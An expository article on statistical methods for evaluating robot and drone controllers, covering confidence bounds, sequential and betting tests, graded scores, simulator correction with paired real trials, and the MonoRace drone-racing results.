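After 5 successes in 5 trials, the uniform prior becomes Beta(6, 1), which gives a 95% probability that the success rate exceeds 60.7%. With the Jeffreys prior, that threshold is 69.4%, and the exact one-sided bound was 54.9%. The probability that the success rate exceeds 90% is 47% with the uniform prior and 71% with the Jeffreys prior. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, but the controller is more likely than not to be at least 90% reliable only under the Jeffreys prior.

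With a stronger prior, the trials can have hardly any influence. Suppose the builder believes, from simulation, that the success rate is around 90%, and expresses this as Beta(18, 2). Before any physical trials, the builder is 95% sure that the rate exceeds 77.4%. Five successes in five trials raise this lower limit only to 81.7%.

All the methods give similar answers for Swift's record, which contains plenty of wins and losses, but they spread out when there are no failures:

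| Two-sided 95% method | 5 of 5: lower limit | 15 of 25: interval | 20 of 20: lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 47.8% | 38.7% to 78.9% | 83.2% |
| Wilson | 56.6% | 40.7% to 76.6% | 83.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 54.1% | 40.6% to 76.6% | 83.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 62.1% | 40.6% to 77.2% | 88.3% |
| Textbook | 100% | 40.8% to 79.2% | 100% |

If no trial fails, running more trials doesn't reduce the influence of the prior. The one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n with the exact method or the uniform prior, but about 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. To support a failure rate below 5%, the exact method needs 59 perfect trials, the uniform prior 58, and the Jeffreys prior 38. A controller with a 5% failure rate would complete 38 trials without a failure 14% of the time. Brown and colleagues recognised the problem in their two-sided intervals and offer a modified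 Jeffreys interval that uses the exact limit when there are no failures.

### Choosing between the two schools

The exact method's guarantee holds for every possible true success rate and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, which matters when the person presenting the evidence also wants to sell the controller. The method's drawback is that it doesn't tell a manager how likely this controller is to be good enough. A confidence bound only describes how often the method goes wrong over many tests.

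A tester can answer the manager's question directly with Bayesian methods. With a uniform prior, the probability that Swift's long-run win rate exceeded 50% is 84%. The tester can also formally include other evidence, such as results from simulation or from an earlier version of the controller. But the answer depends on the prior, and a buyer has no reason to accept one chosen by the seller.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both frequentist and Bayesian intervals. The paper is about language models, but its simulated results are plain successes and failures. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 records for each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials, and counted how often each type of interval included the true rate. Even with 100 trials, the textbook 95% interval included it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian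 interval with a uniform prior came close to their stated rates even with 3 trials, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

The Bayesian interval was bound to perform well on average in this test, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. Real controllers' success rates aren't uniformly distributed, because engineers rarely test a controller that they expect to fail most of the time. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with other distributions, including ones for models expected to do well, and the Bayesian intervals generally met the low standard of doing no worse than the textbook ones.

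Bayesian and frequentist methods give similar bounds when the trials include both successes and failures and the prior is weak. If a controller has succeeded in every one of a few trials, a tester who prefers a Bayesian analysis should report the result under at least two priors, alongside the exact frequentist bound.

### A tighter bound with a random element

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) looked for the tightest lower bound on the success rate that still keeps its guarantee. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded human demonstrations. Without a simulator, testers can judge such a policy only on real trials.

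Because successes come in whole numbers, the exact bound has some slack: for most true success rates, its chance of error is below the permitted 5%. Vincent and colleagues revived a little-used method that removes the slack by adding a random number u, between 0 and 1, to the count of successes before computing the bound. Setting u to zero gives the exact bound, and higher values give higher bounds. Averaged over the random draws, the bound is wrong exactly 5% of the time, and no other method with the same guarantee has a smaller average shortfall below the true rate.

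The lower bound can depend heavily on the random draw, u. After five successes in five trials, it is (0.05/(1 − u))^(1/5), which is 54.9% if u is 0, 63.1% if u is 0.5, and 87.1% if u is 0.9. If u is above 0.95, the method sets the bound at 100%, so one in 20 perfect five-trial records would lead to a claim of perfect reliability. The mathematics is sound, because these absurd bounds are part of the 5% of errors the method permits, but few safety assessors would accept a claim that depends on a random number. A dishonest tester could also keep redrawing u until it gave a high bound.

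With 50 trials, the random element usually matters less. Vincent and colleagues trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table, and then tested it with other objects present. It succeeded in 4 of 50 trials when another red object was in view (lower bound 3.5%) and in 38 of 50 when there was no other red object (lower bound 64.1%). The ordinary exact bounds for these results are 2.8% and 64.0%, so the practical gain was small.

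They also checked the guarantee in simulation on five tasks, changing the colour of an object or the background. For each task they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 trials, and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 further trials. The bounds were correct 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, against a theoretical 95%. Chance can account for that spread, since there were only 100 bounds per task.

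A third experiment compared two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, using another team's published results. It computed a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each at 97.5% confidence so that both would hold together at least 95% of the time. In all three test settings, RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound. Standard tests of which policy is better don't bound each policy's own success rate, and a buyer needs that bound too.

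### Bounding a graded score

A graded score, such as the share of a course that a drone completes, gives more information than success or failure alone. The usual summary, the average score, can hide a small share of terrible runs. Vincent and colleagues instead bound the whole distribution of scores. For every possible score at once, they give an upper limit on the share of future runs that will score at or below it.

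The method takes the observed share of runs at or below each score and adds a fixed margin. The margin depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level, not on the shape of the distribution. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality is a common way to calculate it. For n runs at 95% confidence, it gives a margin of √(−ln(0.05)/(2n)), which is 27.4 percentage points for 20 runs. Vincent and colleagues use an exact calculation that always gives a smaller margin, 26.5 points for 20 runs.

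Suppose a drone flies 20 runs and completes no more than half the course in two of them. The observed share is 10%, so at 95% confidence no more than 36.5% of future runs will end by the halfway point. The same margin of 26.5 percentage points applies at a quarter or nine tenths of the course, and the tester can choose among these thresholds after seeing the scores.

Covering every threshold at once loosens the bound. If the tester had chosen the halfway point in advance and counted each run as a success or a failure, the exact upper bound for 2 failures in 20 would have been 28.3%. The difference is greater when none of the 20 runs ends by the halfway point: the bound on the distribution is still 26.5%, while the zero-failure rule gives 13.9%. A tester who is worried about one particular kind of failure should define it before the trials and count how often it occurs.

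*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which compares four policies on a cheap robot arm, cites Vincent and colleagues' work and a 2026 paper by David Snyder and others on comparing policies by more than success and failure. Much of the field's current work still uses simpler methods. *PACER* and *LLMs as MDP Designers* use Wilson's interval, and *CORE-RL* uses the exact interval.

### What every bound assumes

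These methods all assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Vincent and colleagues warn that a tester breaks this assumption by continuing until enough trials have succeeded, or by letting the light change between trials as the sun sets.

Correlation between trials can greatly weaken the evidence from a short record. If five successes came from one session with a within-group correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the five carry about as much information as 2.8 independent trials. Using 2.8 in the formula for a perfect record lowers the one-sided bound from 54.9% to about 34%. This is only a rough correction, but it changes the bound more than switching among the exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals in the table above.

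Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped results and found that neither the exact interval nor Wilson's included the true rate as often as it should. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups included it often enough at every sample size. That method again had an advantage, because it assumed the model that had produced the data.

The trials must also be run under the conditions of use. The ice-pouring robot's success rate had a lower bound of 64.1% on one table, but the robot succeeded in only 8% of trials on another that differed by a red object. Both results were correct for their own table, but using the first to predict performance on the second would have been badly misleading.

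Finally, the controller and its hardware must stay the same. *PACER* tested eight versions of a policy on two hardware setups, and the best version succeeded in 74 of 100 trials, which gives an exact interval of about 64% to 82%. But that version succeeded in 44 of 50 trials on the first setup (88%) and 30 of 50 on the second (60%), so the combined interval contains neither setup's observed success rate. A factory that installs the second setup should use only that setup's trials, which give an exact interval of about 45% to 74%.

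## Getting more from each real trial

Fifty trials give only a loose bound on one controller's success rate, and the difference between two controllers is even more uncertain because chance affects both results. Developers constantly need such comparisons to learn whether new training data or a different network has helped. They can run fewer physical trials by stopping once the evidence is strong enough, giving credit for partial success, or adding simulated trials. Each method works only under certain conditions.

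### How many trials a comparison takes

Before comparing two controllers, a tester chooses two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. If the true success rates are p₀ and p₁, with average p̄, each controller needs about this many trials:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

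The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the top of the fraction is 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so each controller needs 356 trials.

| True success rates | Trials per controller |
|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 90% | 32 |

With 50 trials per controller, a team would detect an improvement from 60% to 70% less than one time in five, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that the change had failed.

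Running both controllers from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed, because the tester then looks only at the conditions where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the controllers disagree on 30% of the conditions. The same assumption gives 234 pairs for a 10-point difference, compared with 356 unmatched trials per controller. But two controllers with success rates of 60% and 70% would disagree 46% of the time if their outcomes were unrelated, and matching then wouldn't reduce the number of trials. The 30% is a guess, because papers don't report how often controllers disagree.

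### Checking the results too often

A tester who plans 356 trials per controller, but checks the results early and stops if the difference is already significant, will get too many false positives from an ordinary test. Each check is another chance for a large difference to appear by luck. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each check includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With ten checks it is about 19%, and a tester who never stopped checking would eventually find a significant difference between two identical controllers.

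Extending an inconclusive test causes the same error. If a team runs 50 trials per controller, finds no significant difference, runs 50 more and tests all 100 together, its false-positive rate is about 8%.

A tester who plans exactly five checks can bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5% by testing at about the 1.6% level each time. But robot trials usually finish one at a time, and a tester would rather be able to stop after any of them.

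### Deciding in advance where to stop

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP for comparing an old controller with a new one. The tester runs the two in pairs, after fixing the significance level and the maximum number of pairs. STEP tracks each controller's successes and the number of pairs so far. The order of the results doesn't matter, because the test assumes that trials are independent and the success rates constant.

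For each number of pairs, STEP divides the possible results into three regions. In the first, the tester stops and declares the new controller better. In the second, the tester stops and declares the old one better. In the third, the tester runs another pair. If the results are still in the third region after the last permitted pair, the test ends without a decision.

Suppose a tester setting these regions will accept a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the new controller, and wants to stop as soon as it leads by three successes. This error is hardest to avoid when both controllers succeed half the time, because equally good controllers then get different results most often. In each pair of trials, there is a 25% chance that only the new controller succeeds and a 25% chance that only the old one does.

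| Pairs run | Chance of a lead of three for the first time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 6.5% |

The tester can therefore stop at a lead of three after three or four pairs, but also allowing this after five would push the total above 5%. From the fifth pair on, the tester could require a bigger lead. Alternatively, the tester could stop at a lead of three after the fifth pair with a probability of 41%, which would use up exactly the remaining 1.1 percentage points. STEP allows such random decisions because they make the best regions easier to compute. As with Vincent and colleagues' randomised bound, a buyer would want proof that nobody redrew the random number.

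The example uses nearly all of the 5% on the first four pairs. This works well if the new controller is far better, but it leaves almost nothing for a close comparison, which takes many pairs to settle. The project page *Sequential Testing for Efficient Policy (STEP) Comparison* calls this allocation a risk budget, which the tester can set according to what they expect. STEP then makes the stopping regions as large as the budget permits, while keeping the chance of a false positive within the limit for any two success rates where the new controller is no better.

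Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests, with the largest savings in the closest comparisons. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated trials.

### Evidence as a betting score

Anytime-valid tests take a different approach, in which the evidence is the money won by an imaginary gambler. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use it in a method called N-SCORE. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each pair of trials, bets some of it that the new controller will do better. After the pair, the gambler's money X changes according to

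Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores in that pair (1 for success, 0 for failure), and ξ is the share of the money that the gambler stakes, from 0 to 1. For a test at the 5% level, the tester stops and declares the new controller better if the gambler's money ever reaches $20, which is $1 divided by 0.05.

With a stake of 0.5, a pair multiplies the money by 1.5 if only the new controller succeeds, halves it if only the old one does, and leaves it unchanged if both succeed or both fail. Eight wins in a row turn $1 into $25.63. Nine wins and a loss give $19.22, just short of the target, and a tenth win raises this to $28.83.

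If the new controller is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds $1. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were 6%, a gambler who stopped there would have at least $1.20 on average, which is impossible. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results. This is Ville's inequality.

The guarantee holds for any stake chosen before the pair runs, but the speed of the test depends on the stake. With a stake of 1, the gambler reaches $20 after five straight wins but is left with nothing after a single loss. N-SCORE chooses a new stake before each pair, using the scores so far to estimate which stake will make the money grow fastest.

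Sequential testing helps most when the controllers differ more than the tester planned for. Suppose a tester uses a constant stake of 0.22, which is close to ideal for success rates of 60% and 70%. If those are the true rates, the gambler takes about 280 pairs on average to reach $20. A fixed one-sided test with 80% power needs 281, so the betting test saves almost no trials on average. But if the new controller's true success rate is 90%, the same bets reach $20 after about 55 pairs, while the fixed test would still require all 281.

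Betting tests also use somewhat more trials than necessary, because their actual false-positive rate is usually below the permitted one. In simulated comparisons covering 35 pairs of success rates, with up to 1,000 trials per controller, STEP took an average of 95 trials per controller, N-SCORE about 118, and WSR, an older betting method, 225. STEP is therefore the better choice if each trial only succeeds or fails.

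### Betting on a reliability claim

A tester can use the same idea to check a claim about a single controller, such as the claim that it fails less than 5% of the time. The gambler then bets against a failure rate of 5% or more, multiplying the money by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. These numbers suit a controller that really fails 1% of the time. At a true failure rate of 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1, so the bet is fair, and at higher failure rates it is unfavourable. The tester can stop as soon as the money reaches $20:

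| Failures so far | Trials needed, number of failures allowed set in advance | Trials needed, betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

The betting test takes about a fifth to a quarter more trials in each row, but the tester doesn't have to choose a row beforehand. A controller that fails 1% of the time would pass after about 120 trials on average, while one that fails 5% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. If the gambler staked everything on each trial, the first failure would end the test, and reaching $20 would take 59 successes, the same number the zero-failure rule requires.

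### Comparing many controllers

The 5% limit applies to one comparison. A team with four controllers can make six pairwise comparisons. If all four controllers are equally good and the team tests each pair at the 5% level, it has about a 20% chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons and an overall error rate of 5%, each comparison is tested at 0.83%. A fixed test to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% then needs 550 trials per controller instead of 356. A betting test must reach $120 instead of $20, which takes about 60% more pairs at a constant stake. The Toyota Research Institute's study of large behaviour models generally used this correction, according to Abuelsamen.

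Snyder and colleagues applied the correction to four controllers from RoboArena, a project that collects robot evaluations from several institutions. N-SCORE found a difference between every pair, using 1,419 trials in total. WSR used 1,881 trials and did not find a difference between two of the controllers, even with all 641 available trials of each.

A team that only wants to know whether any of three new controllers beats the current one can make three comparisons instead of six, so it needs to reach only $60. It has to choose those three before seeing results, because picking the most promising pair afterwards and testing it at the 5% level would bring back the false positives that the correction was meant to prevent.

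### Giving credit for partial success

If one controller completes 90% of a task in every trial and another never moves, both have a success rate of zero. A graded score distinguishes them, and because it uses more information from each trial, it can often distinguish controllers in fewer trials. N-SCORE works with any score that has a fixed minimum and maximum, once the tester rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The betting formula stays the same. If the new controller completes five of six steps and the old one completes two, r₁ − r₀ is 0.5, and the gambler wins half as much as when the new controller fully succeeds and the old one fails completely.

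Snyder and colleagues tested this on recorded trials from the Toyota study. They compared a controller trained on many tasks and then further on one with a controller trained on that task alone. The study included 50 physical trials per controller on each of five tasks, scored using rubrics with six to eight levels of partial credit. The table shows how many trials per controller each test would have used before finding a difference.

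| Physical task | Success or failure, STEP | Graded score, N-SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut an apple | no decision after 50 | 29 |
| Clean up litter | no decision after 50 | 36 |
| Fit a bicycle rotor | no decision after 50 | no decision after 50 |
| All trials, both controllers | 376 | 286 |

The fixed plan had used 500 trials. STEP would have saved 25% of them, and N-SCORE with graded scores would have saved 43%. WSR, the older betting method, would have saved slightly more, at 48%. Snyder and colleagues put the saving from graded scores at about 45%. In simulation, where the fixed plan used 2,000 trials, STEP would have needed 1,280 and N-SCORE with graded scores 598.

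In the most striking result, as Abuelsamen cites it, establishing a difference between controllers took 80 trials using success and failure but only 18 using a continuous score. The original table gives 77 and 18 trials per controller for a fruit-separating task. The trials were simulated, and the score gave partial credit in steps rather than continuously. No physical task showed a reduction that large. All these reductions come from replaying existing trials, and a new set of trials with the same controllers would stop after a different number.

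On the apple and litter tasks, the graded test found a difference where the success-or-failure test found none. The graded test may have detected a real improvement sooner, or the better-scoring controller may have got further through the task without finishing it more often. The graded test compares only average scores, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

This is a problem when only completion matters. Suppose controller A always completes the first five of six steps but never the last, and controller B completes all six in 70% of trials and none in the rest. A's average score is 0.83 and B's is 0.70, so with enough trials A will come out better on a graded test, although it never finishes the task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake-flipping robot, which rarely served the pancake, would also have scored well on most rubrics.

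A rubric's weights can also hide harm. The Toyota rubrics weighted every step equally, but dropping a knife at the last step may matter more than missing a grasp at the first. A tester could give no credit to any trial with a safety stop or a dropped item, as long as this rule is in the rubric before the trials begin. Graded comparisons are most useful during development, when a team wants to know quickly whether a change has helped. The tester still has to count failures to support a claim that the arm fails in fewer than 5% of picks.

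Stopping early also leaves little evidence about the success rate itself. Even if the better controller had succeeded in all 18 trials, the exact one-sided lower bound would be only 84.7%, and that formula is valid only if the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. After a sequential test, Abuelsamen recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true success rate with the stated confidence, however many trials the tester runs. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

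### Sequential tests and shared sessions

Snyder and colleagues assume that every trial draws its conditions independently from the same distribution. If trials within a session resemble one another, a sequential test can reach a wrong conclusion after only a few trials. A camera position that happens to favour the new controller could produce eight wins in one morning, and the tester would stop before anyone moved the camera.

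Because N-SCORE can use graded scores, the tester can get round this by averaging each controller's score over a session and entering the two averages as one pair. The gambler then makes one bet per session, and only the sessions need to be independent. But this takes many sessions. With the maximum stake and a steady difference of 0.3 between the averages, the gambler needs 12 to reach $20.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

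Simulated trials take few resources to run, but a simulator's average score can differ from the real one by an unknown amount. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that estimates this difference from a small number of paired trials, in which the same controller attempts the same task under matching conditions in reality and in simulation.

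Let Y be the real score under some condition and f the simulated score. The tester draws conditions at random, runs N of them only in simulation and n of them in both, and computes

estimate = (1/N) × Σ fⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first average covers the N simulation-only trials, and the second covers the n pairs. If the simulator scores 10 percentage points too high on average, the first will be 10 points too high and the second will be −10 on average, so the errors cancel. This works for any average error, provided both sets of conditions come from the same distribution. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired simulations in the first average, which changes little when N is large.

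The correction itself comes from only n real trials, so it is uncertain too. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With real trials alone it would be Var(Y)/n. Running more simulations shrinks only the first term, so the method helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). Writing ρ for the correlation between real and simulated scores,

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ × √(Var(Y) × Var(f))

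If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) × Var(Y), and the simulator helps only when ρ exceeds 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, the variance of the difference is a fifth of the variance of the real scores. At ρ = 0, it is twice the variance of the real scores, so the correction adds more noise than it removes.

### What pairing saved on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and placed them on a plate or in a box. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took up to 2,100 more models from a public library for the extra simulations. They tested one controller that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and another, π0, a general-purpose controller that they had trained further on seven objects. Trials received partial credit for steps such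 as grasping the object. For each experiment, the team repeated the calculation with 100 random selections of 60 paired trials.

| Experiment | Average real score | Average simulated score, same trials | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, other objects | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
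| π0, four object positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato controller, the 700 extra simulations averaged 0.174, so the corrected estimate is 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be √(0.104/60) = 0.042 with 60 real trials alone. For the correction it is √(0.054/60) = 0.030, and the extra simulations add very little to that error.

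It would take about 116 trials to reach a standard error of 0.030 with real trials alone, so this arithmetic suggests a saving of nearly half. The measured saving was only about half as large as that, because SureSim's intervals are guaranteed for any number of trials and any distribution of scores. They therefore have to allow for the full range of the difference between a real and a simulated score, which is −1 to 1, while a real score lies between 0 and 1.

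With π0 in the three easier positions, the extra simulations averaged 0.928, so the corrected estimate is 0.928 + (0.983 − 0.932) = 0.979. The standard error rises from 0.015 to 0.022, which makes 60 paired trials only as informative as about 29 ordinary ones. The simulator's average was within about five percentage points of the real one, but its results didn't predict which attempts would go badly. Before running thousands of simulations, a tester should therefore check the variance of the differences in a first batch of pairs, as well as how closely the averages match.

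When trials can only succeed or fail, a large gap between the simulated and real averages can also rule the method out. Abuelsamen cites a controller from the AutoEval project that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials (12%) but 47 of 50 real ones (94%). At those rates, the correlation between simulated and real results can't exceed about 0.09, even if every simulated success corresponds to a real one. The variance of the differences between them would be at least 2.6 times the variance of the real results.

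### Conditions for using simulated trials

The correlation between simulated and real results depends partly on how the tester runs the simulator. A small change in an object's position can turn a success into a failure, so one simulated attempt is a poor predictor of one real attempt. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the simulated and real runs. They also simulated 20 positions within a two-centimetre square around each real one and averaged the scores, which required no extra physical trials.

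The objects in the extra simulations need to resemble those in the real trials. In the experiment with π0 in four positions, the simulator's average was 0.820 for the objects with real trials and 0.772 for the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.777, below the real average of 0.825. This lower figure is the better estimate if both sets of objects are fair samples of what the robot will meet, but if the library objects are just harder, it describes a mixture of objects that nobody intends to use. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, and treat their 120 objects as an approximation.

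A tester also can't compute both the corrected and the real-only interval and report the narrower one at its original confidence. SureSim's hedged version accounts for this by dividing the permitted error between the two intervals. With a total error rate of 10%, it allots 7.5% to the corrected interval and 2.5% to the real-only one.

Another way to use the simulator, control variates, weights the simulated scores according to their correlation ρ with the real ones. In theory this could reduce the variance to (1 − ρ²) times that of the real scores, so any nonzero correlation helps. In practice the tester has to estimate both the correlation and the variance from the same few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested the method with one simulator standing in for reality, its intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulated trials, so they did not use it as a baseline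 in the physical experiments.

Simulation is least likely to help with a controller that is already very reliable. Suppose a warehouse arm fails in 1% of both real and simulated picks. The simulator saves real trials only if more than half of the failures happen on the same picks in both. In 72 paired picks the arm would probably fail once or not at all, so the tester could not tell whether the failures overlap that much. A simulator may also predict one measure well and another badly. Bahnam and colleagues' drone simulator did well on completion times but badly on crashes. The tester therefore has to check how well simulated results predict real ones on the measure used in the claim.

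## What the best and worst runs show

Success rates and average scores use every trial, but public claims about learned controllers often rest on a single run, such as a fastest lap or a spectacular crash. These are outlier performances, far better or far worse than the controller's typical run. A best run proves that the controller can do something once, but it is weak evidence of how often, partly because the same controller tends to produce a better best run when its builders make more attempts.

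### How the best improves with more attempts

Suppose a share F of a controller's runs are faster than some target time. The chance that at least one of n independent runs beats the target is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If 10% of runs beat 16 seconds, a tester has a 10% chance of seeing such a time in one run and a 79% chance of seeing at least one in 15 runs.

When times follow a bell curve, the expected best depends only on the mean, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) and the number of attempts. Suppose controller A averages 17.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.2, and controller B averages 17.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.0:

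| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations below the mean | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17.00 s | 17.30 s |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16.77 s | 16.14 s |
| 15 | 1.74 | 16.65 s | 15.56 s |
| 25 | 1.97 | 16.61 s | 15.33 s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.50 s | 14.79 s |

B is slower on average and less predictable than A, but if each controller makes 15 attempts, B's fastest run will beat A's about 99 times in 100. In single races, A would win 62% of the time. The slowest of 15 runs would average 17.35 seconds for A and 19.04 seconds for B.

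Real lap times don't follow a bell curve exactly. The motors and the course set a limit on speed, so a controller already close to that limit improves its best time more slowly than the table suggests. Crashes produce no lap time, so a list of best times omits them.

If two equally fast racers make 25 and 9 independent attempts, the one with 25 has a 25/34, or 74%, chance of setting the best time, whatever the distribution of times. Swift had 25 races in Zurich and Vanover had 9, so Swift's half-second advantage in best time is weaker evidence than it looks.

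After 15 runs, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is 1 in 16. At 90% confidence, between 0.3% and 18% of future runs will be at least as fast as the best of the 15. The lower figure is 1 − 0.95^(1/15) and the upper one is 1 − 0.05^(1/15). A range that wide is of little use to a buyer who needs that speed every day.

### MonoRace and the fastest time

MAVLab, a drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology, won in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025 with a system called MonoRace. The team's paper appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026. The drone uses one camera and a motion sensor to estimate its position, and a small neural network turns that estimate directly into motor commands.

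The main event, the Grand Challenge, was a time trial of two laps through 11 gates. Each team had 15 minutes on the track, and only its fastest time counted. A team could fly as often as it liked in that time, according to *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026), a paper from another finalist.

Under this rule, a team that crashes loses time and has to make repairs, but its score doesn't drop. MAVLab won with a network named M17, which completed five of its seven flights (71%). At that rate, M17 would have a 98% chance of completing at least one of three attempts, but only a 36% chance of completing all three. The rule therefore suits a fast controller that often crashes, while a user who needs every flight to succeed would want a different controller.

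M17 won in 17.225 seconds, according to A2RL (2025), the racing league that co-organised the event. Another network, M16, set the paper's best-known time, 16.56 seconds, in the separate knockout tournament against human pilots. The team measured that time using the drone's own position estimate, while the organisers' radio timing gave 16.59 seconds.

| Knockout heat | Network | Drone's time | Human pilot | Pilot's time |
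|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 s | Vicent | none |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau | none |
| Final | M16 | none | Yuki | none |

None of the three former world champions has a finishing time from the heats they flew against the MonoRace drone, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* credits it with faster times than theirs. The drone was certainly fast, since two pilots who finished a heat between the losing semi-finalists took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. But it won its first two heats by finishing when its opponent had no recorded finish.

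Neither side has a finishing time for the final, and how the organisers decided it is unclear. Bahnam and colleagues count it as a win without giving a reason. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* and A2RL also say that the drone beat the humans, but neither describes the end of the race. Drone Champions League's *A2RL x DCL Autonomous Drone Championship Sets New Benchmark in Autonomous Racing* calls the team's result against the humans "a strong finish". Under the Zurich rules, if both drones crashed, the one that got farther would win. Abu Dhabi may have used a similar rule, but that is a guess.

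Three wins in three heats give a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 37% on the long-run win rate, even if one fixed controller had flown all three. But MAVLab flew two networks, first M17 and then M16, which it had made by retraining M17. M16 has a recorded finish in one of its two heats, a result compatible with almost any long-run finish rate.

The finishing times look repeatable. M17 took 17.225 seconds in the Grand Challenge and 17.18 in the quarter-final, a difference of less than a twentieth of a second. Two finishes are few, but they suggest that a given network takes nearly the same time whenever it completes the course. If so, the best time is a fair guide to how fast the drone usually finishes, and the main uncertainty is whether it finishes.

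### Trading speed for reliability

Bahnam and colleagues used six networks at the competition and named each after its fastest real time, rounded down to the second. M23, the slowest, was the most reliable. It succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, a rate of 88.4% with an exact 95% interval of 75% to 96%.

The team made the slower networks safer in several ways. In training, M23 earned no extra reward for progress faster than 10 metres per second, while M17's limit of 99 was too high to matter. M23 also had to fly through simulated gate openings 40 centimetres wide, so that it would stay near the centre of the real 1.5-metre openings. For M16, most of the simulated openings were 55 centimetres wide. The simulator varied most physical properties of M23's drone by 50% either way, compared with 40% for M17. The team changed these settings together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

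According to Bahnam and colleagues, the aggressive networks were consistently faster and the cautious ones more reliable. This trade-off is plausible given how they trained the networks, but the published counts for M17 and M23 can't establish it. M17 succeeded in five of seven flights, which gives an interval of 29% to 96% for its success rate, and M23's interval lies entirely within that range.

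A cautious design doesn't guarantee a finish either. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry from KAIST, a South Korean university, as prioritising robustness and consistent performance. The entry came third in the Grand Challenge with a top speed of 43 km/h, less than half MonoRace's. It has no finishing time for its knockout heat against Rousseau.

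The choice between M17 and M23 depends on the use. If their observed rates were exactly right, M23 would complete three flights in a row 69% of the time, nearly twice as often as M17. A racing team might still prefer M17, because a human who finished in 19 seconds would beat even M23's best flight. MAVLab suggests that fast drones could one day deliver blood samples, and for that job M23's extra six seconds would matter much less than M17's extra crashes.

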